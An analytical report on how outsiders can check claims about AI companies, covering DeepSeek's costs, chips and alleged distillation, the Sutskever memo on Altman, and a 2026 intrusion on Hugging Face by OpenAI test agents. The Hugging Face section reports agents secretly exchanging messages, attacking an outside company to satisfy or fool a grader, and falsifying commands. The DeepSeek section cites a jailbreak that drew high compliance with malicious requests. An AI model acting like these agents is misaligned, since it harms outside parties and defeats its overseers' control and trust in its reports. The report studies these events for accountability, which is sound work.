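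| It copied American models | OpenAI, Anthropic, the committee | The companies can see who uses their models, and compete with DeepSeek | Some support, but the extent is open |
| User data passes through systems linked to a Chinese state telecom company | Feroot Security, then the committee | Feroot could read the website's code, and sells security services | Link confirmed, transfers not observed |
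| Its models repeat Chinese propaganda | The committee | Anyone can test this | Government tests support it |
| China is three months behind | An unnamed American AI executive | Probably knows one company's private models, and may gain from alarm | Open |

The cost figure comes from DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on its V3 model. The company multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, and stated that the total left out earlier research and trial runs. Many people still took it for the whole cost of building the model. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion. Both figures could be right, because the first is the rent for a single run and the second is the price of equipment that lasts for years.

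An outsider can test whether the reported chip time is feasible. Training takes about six arithmetic operations for each active parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each fragment of text. V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time, and DeepSeek reported training it on 14.8 trillion fragments, so training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The main stage reportedly took 2.664 million chip hours, so each chip would have performed about 340 trillion operations a second. DeepSeek said it used H800 chips, and this is roughly a third of their rated speed at standard precision. Well-run projects achieve such rates, so the reported chip time is believable, but an outsider can't tell from this arithmetic which chips DeepSeek used or how many failed runs came first.

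The committee hedged its claims about chips. Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP wrote in a summary that DeepSeek had "reportedly" used more than 60,000 Nvidia chips, which "may" have reached it in breach of export controls. The total alone is weak evidence of smuggling. According to Tech Policy Press, Nvidia had designed one of its chips, the H20, to comply with the controls, and needed no licence to sell it to China until 15 April 2025, the day before the committee's report. An investigator would need to know how many chips of each type DeepSeek had and when it bought them.

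Unnamed American officials made stronger claims. One told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to get restricted chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia, and another told Reuters in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained a new model on Nvidia's most advanced chips. The officials may have seen shipping records or intercepted messages, but they published nothing that a reader could check. Nvidia had responded to the first claim by saying that DeepSeek used lawfully acquired H800s. Nvidia had sales records to draw on, but it also had a large business in China to protect.

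A later letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP accused Nvidia of giving DeepSeek extensive technical support. According to Reuters, the committee had obtained internal Nvidia documents, one of which gave V3's training time as 2.788 million hours. DeepSeek had already published that number, so if Nvidia's staff copied it, the document is circular reporting and not confirmation from a second company.

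The copying claim concerns distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The House Select Committee on the CCP called it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had done this unlawfully. Gizmodo dropped the hedge, reporting that the committee had concluded that DeepSeek trained its models on data from ChatGPT. Claims Journal's *DeepSeek Poses ‘Profound’ Security Threat, US House Panel Claims* (2025) noted that the committee's evidence included testimony from OpenAI, whose prices DeepSeek was undercutting.

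Some users thought DeepSeek had deliberately trained V3 on ChatGPT's answers, because the model identified itself as ChatGPT. This is weak evidence, because the web contains a lot of text from ChatGPT and a model trained only on web pages might give the same answer. In a *Nature* article in September 2025, DeepSeek denied deliberate distillation but accepted that its web data contained answers from OpenAI's models. Anthropic offered more specific evidence in February 2026, when it said it had traced more than 150,000 exchanges with its own models to DeepSeek. If Anthropic's logs are accurate, they show that DeepSeek collected answers from the company's models, but not how much those answers improved DeepSeek's own models.

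Outsiders could check the claim about user data more directly. Feroot found code on DeepSeek's login page that linked it to China Mobile, a telecom company the United States had banned. The Associated Press asked other experts to look, and they found the code too. None of them saw data go to China Mobile when they tested logins in North America, though they couldn't rule it out for other users. The committee stated that DeepSeek does send Americans' data through infrastructure linked to China Mobile, which those tests did not show.

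The best evidence about DeepSeek concerns how its models behave, because anyone can download and test them. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models it tested. When testers used a common jailbreak, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The centre belongs to a department that promotes American industry, but sceptics can repeat its tests.

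The committee wrote to Nvidia for answers and recommended new limits on exports and on federal purchases of Chinese models. The disputed facts about chips affect which policy makes sense. If DeepSeek succeeded with smuggled chips, the government needs to enforce its existing rules better. If it succeeded with chips it bought legally, enforcement would have changed nothing, and the government must decide whether to tighten the rules or accept their limited effect.

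### The memo to OpenAI's board

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of the company's employees threatened to leave, and within five days Altman had an agreement to return. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a board member, had earlier sent the three independent directors a 52-page memo about Altman that included screenshots of messages. In a deposition on 1 October 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, Sutskever described how he wrote the memo.

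In the memo, Sutskever accused Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. He testified that most of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and that he had believed what she told him. He had often worked with Altman himself, so he did not rely on her for everything, but some of the memo's claims had passed through several people.

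| Claim | How it reached the directors | What anyone had checked |
|---|---|---|
| Altman said company lawyers had excused a model from a safety review | Murati | Murati had asked the top lawyer, who did not know where Altman got that idea |
| Altman had lost an earlier job, at the investment firm Y Combinator, for similar conduct | Brad Lightcap, an OpenAI executive, told Murati, who told Sutskever | Sutskever did not ask Lightcap |
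| Altman said that one director, Tasha McCauley, wanted another, Helen Toner, to leave | Altman told Sutskever | The directors compared accounts, and McCauley denied it |
| Altman did not tell the board before releasing ChatGPT | The directors' own experience | They knew at first hand |

The first and third rows follow the journalist Keach Hagey's account. The Y Combinator story is the weakest of the four. Paul Graham, the firm's founder, later wrote that it had not fired Altman but had asked him to choose between the two jobs. Graham is a friend of Altman's, but unlike anyone in the memo's chain of sources, he took part in the decision. Sutskever acknowledged in the deposition that he had known some things only secondhand, and said he had learned how important firsthand knowledge is.

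The 2026 trial added sworn testimony but limited corroboration. In a video recording, Murati said that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. She had supplied much of the memo, so she was repeating her own account, although doing so under oath makes it more likely that she believed it. Sutskever said he had been considering his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year. Both testified in a case brought by a competitor, whose lawyers had reason to seek testimony that hurt Altman.

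Toner has given the fullest defence of the board. She said in 2024 that the directors learned about ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's investment fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about safety procedures. She argued that the directors could not question him first because he would have worked to stop them as soon as he suspected anything. In the terms used for Tarsk, she thought the threat was likely to strike while the board was still checking.

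This is a good reason not to confront Altman early, and probably not to ask Lightcap, who worked closely with him. It is a weaker reason to skip quieter checks, such as having a lawyer question Murati and examine her original messages. The directors also didn't need to prove every story in the memo. A board has to rely on what its chief executive tells it, so several false statements or omissions that the directors had witnessed themselves could justify losing trust in him.

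The directors were much less prepared for the consequences of removing Altman. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. The board gave staff almost no evidence, which made a revolt more likely. Suppose the directors were 90 percent sure that Altman had misled them. Removing him could still have been a mistake if the decision was unlikely to last, because the less likely an action is to work, the more certain they needed to be that the claim behind it was true.

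OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which examined more than 30,000 documents. In its March 2024 summary of the firm's findings, OpenAI said that the old board had acted within its discretion after a breakdown in trust, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also said that the old board had acted in haste, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. OpenAI did not publish the full review, so outsiders can't tell which of the memo's claims the lawyers confirmed.

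### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills on a set of problems called ExploitGym. Several early statements about the attack needed correcting within weeks.

| First account | What later reports found |
|---|---|
| 16 July, Hugging Face: the model is unknown, either a jailbroken commercial one or an unrestricted open one | The agents ran on OpenAI's own models, in an internal test with reduced safeguards |
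| 21 July, OpenAI: the models wanted the test's solutions | Most agents already had the answers and were trying to satisfy or fool the grader |
| 21 July, OpenAI: its security team discovered the activity internally | Its alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced the attack |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that the company did not know which model was responsible. It offered two possibilities, but neither was correct. The attack came from a developer's own test that had gone wrong. OpenAI didn't know either. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) recounts that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI connected its own agents to the attack on 20 July.

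In its first public account the next day, OpenAI (2026) called its findings preliminary but wrote that "all evidence" suggested the models were fixated on finding a solution. Fortune (2026) repeated that explanation on 29 July. A month later, two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published a different explanation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents that should have worked alone had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in contact joined the attack. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, wrote in a summary with the same title that the agents had found a way to produce any answer within four hours but thought the grader would also check how they had got it, so they looked for information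 about the grader.

They were wrong about the grader. OpenAI's version checked only the answer, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

The evidence on motive is less clear-cut than the headlines suggested. The investigators used AI to label the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The AI found interest in the grader in 97 of them, and interest in solutions or other agents' attempts in 89. When required to choose a main motive, it chose the grader for about 60 and solutions or attempts for about 30. METR cautioned that nobody had closely checked the labels and that the two motives were often hard to separate. An agent that expected the grader to examine its method would still have found someone else's worked solution useful. OpenAI's first account was therefore incomplete rather than simply false.

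OpenAI's August account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), gives both explanations. It first describes looking up solutions as a primary driver of the incident, then explains that most agents had the answers and kept going because of the grader. A reader who stopped after the first explanation would think that OpenAI and METR disagreed.

The two August reports are also not fully independent. The investigators worked from OpenAI's data, and their findings informed OpenAI's report. They spent six days at the company. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could redact what they published. On their first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, they received nearly 1,200 transcripts, selected more broadly, and some of their conclusions changed. For example, they had thought a name in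 the messages referred to a phase of a project, but it was an agent's name.

The investigators had over a thousand very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. A version of that model had carried out about 5 percent of the activity in the attack. The investigators found that it sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI did not pay them but gave them about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. They disclosed all this, so readers can judge how much to discount the findings.

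The dispute about motive made little difference to the first decisions, because whatever the agents wanted, OpenAI had to stop them and Hugging Face had to lock them out. Motive matters more for preventing another attack. If agents want solutions, a company can hide the solutions better. If they will attack outsiders to satisfy a grader on a problem they can't solve, the company also needs to give them an acceptable way to stop. Of the 898 problems, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93 percent of the problems the agents discussed were among those 198.

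OpenAI had received warnings before the attack. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but OpenAI says that the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the messages or understand their importance. The company repaired the affected system and resumed testing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the warnings as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. They look more ominous in hindsight than they did in June, but holding back one set of tests while somebody traced the messages would have delayed research by perhaps a few weeks, a small loss compared with an attack on another company.

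### What outsiders can check

The three cases suggest that an outsider can usually retest how a released model behaves and can sometimes check whether a claimed number is feasible, but needs the company's help to check almost anything else.

| Subject of the claim | What an outsider can do | What it takes to go further |
|---|---|---|
| A released model's behaviour | Repeat the test | Access to versions the company has not released |
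| An unreleased model's behaviour | Very little | The model itself, or complete transcripts |
| Chips | Estimate from sales and power use | Purchase records, serial numbers, a visit to the site |
| Training cost and data | Check the arithmetic | Training logs and accounts |
| Conduct and intentions | Compare public statements | Internal messages, witnesses under oath |

Even a model's behaviour can become impossible to retest. After the attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model that had done most of the damage. This was prudent, but it prevented investigators from putting the model in similar situations to see what it would do. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier incidents.

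A company's refusal to give investigators such access is weak evidence that it is hiding something. Companies with nothing to hide also guard their trade secrets, so a refusal is nearly as likely when the claim against the company is false as when it is true. Granting access is more informative, particularly if investigators choose what to examine, because agreeing is riskier for a guilty company than for an innocent one.

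Records also have limits. The agents' written reasoning gave the investigators a running account of why each participant acted, which historians of the OpenAI board lack. But a model's written reasoning may leave out what actually drove its behaviour. At least 7 percent of the transcripts also contained commands that agents had deliberately falsified. The falsifications the investigators found were obvious, small-scale tests, but a successful one would have been harder to find.

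### Whether knowing a rival's progress lowers risk

In a well-known model of AI races, better information about rivals can increase the danger. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the model in 2016 in *Racing to the Precipice*, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it.

In a simple version, two teams each have a capability between 0 and 1, drawn at random. Each chooses a safety level *s*, also between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI will not cause a disaster if the team wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the higher capability minus safety wins. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

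Suppose both teams know both capabilities and the leader is ahead by *d*. The other team can overtake only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − *d*, which would be worth about *s* − *d* to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). It will hold back if the second value is at least as large as the first, which requires

*s* ≤ *d*/*e*

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of *d*/*e*, capped at 1. When *e* is 1, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 30 percent, and a lead of 0.1 allows 10 percent. The average gap between two such random capabilities is one third, so the average chance of disaster is two thirds.

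If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, both choose a safety level of one half. At that level, cutting safety slightly raises a team's chance of winning just enough to offset the added chance of disaster. The risk of disaster is then 50 percent instead of 67 percent. Knowledge raises the risk because teams in a close race learn that it is close.

These results depend on strong assumptions. The teams choose only once, can't make agreements, and suffer equally from a disaster. They also know the true capabilities either exactly or not at all, whereas real decision-makers read claims such as "three months behind". Judging by the model, a leading team that accepted an exaggerated report of a rival's progress as fact could cut safety even though its real lead was comfortable.

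Two papers from 2026 study firms that can stop racing. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rivals', and the most advanced technology creates a risk of disaster for everyone. When that risk is high relative to profits, each firm would prefer to stop if and only if its rivals stop. If firms can't reliably observe whether their rivals have stopped, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each waits for the others to give up first. Knowing what rivals are doing could lower the risk here, because a firm that stopped would quickly learn whether the others had followed.

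The models' results differ partly because they concern different information. A report that a rival is close behind gives a team a reason to hurry, while a reliable report that the rival has stopped gives it a reason to stop too. Governments that want to reduce the danger therefore gain more by verifying that a rival has paused than by publishing estimates of its lead.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) adds a delay between what a firm has developed and what its rivals can see. It also assumes that a new capability creates risk only after the firm deploys it. The intrusion at Hugging Face contradicts this second assumption, because OpenAI never meant to release the main model involved. Rivals and governments watching only released models would have had no sign of it before the attack.

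### The US–China incident channel

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the White House announced a channel for the United States and China to contact each other about AI incidents. It also announced a separate dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, according to an AFP report in Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would qualify or what each side would disclose.

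Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue had begun and would cover how to test advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. Two days later, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described the channel as still under development.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country would be a likely reason to use the channel. Both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental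 attack that shuts down a hospital.

The events of July show why the domestic rules matter. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company, American officials could not have said before 20 July whose agents they were, because OpenAI itself did not know. Chinese officials would have had several days to decide whether the attack was deliberate. If the United States had told them early that it was checking its own laboratories, they would have learned little about who was responsible, but they might have had a reason to wait.

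The channel could also carry exaggerated reports. VOA summarised a Reuters account as saying that nearly 700 agents had tried to conceal their activity by falsifying logs. The investigators found falsified commands in about 96 transcripts. Nearly all of these commands were small tests meant for an automated grader, and the investigators found little sign that agents wanted to deceive people. An official who read only the summary might conclude that nearly 700 agents had been hiding from their owners.

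A denial sent through the channel would be weak evidence, since a government that had ordered an attack would deny it too. An admission would be much stronger evidence, because a government would rarely accept blame for an attack it had nothing to do with. For a denial to be credible, the sender would have to include something the other side could check. For example, it could give the time it shut down a set of agents, which the victim could compare with its own records of when the attack stopped.
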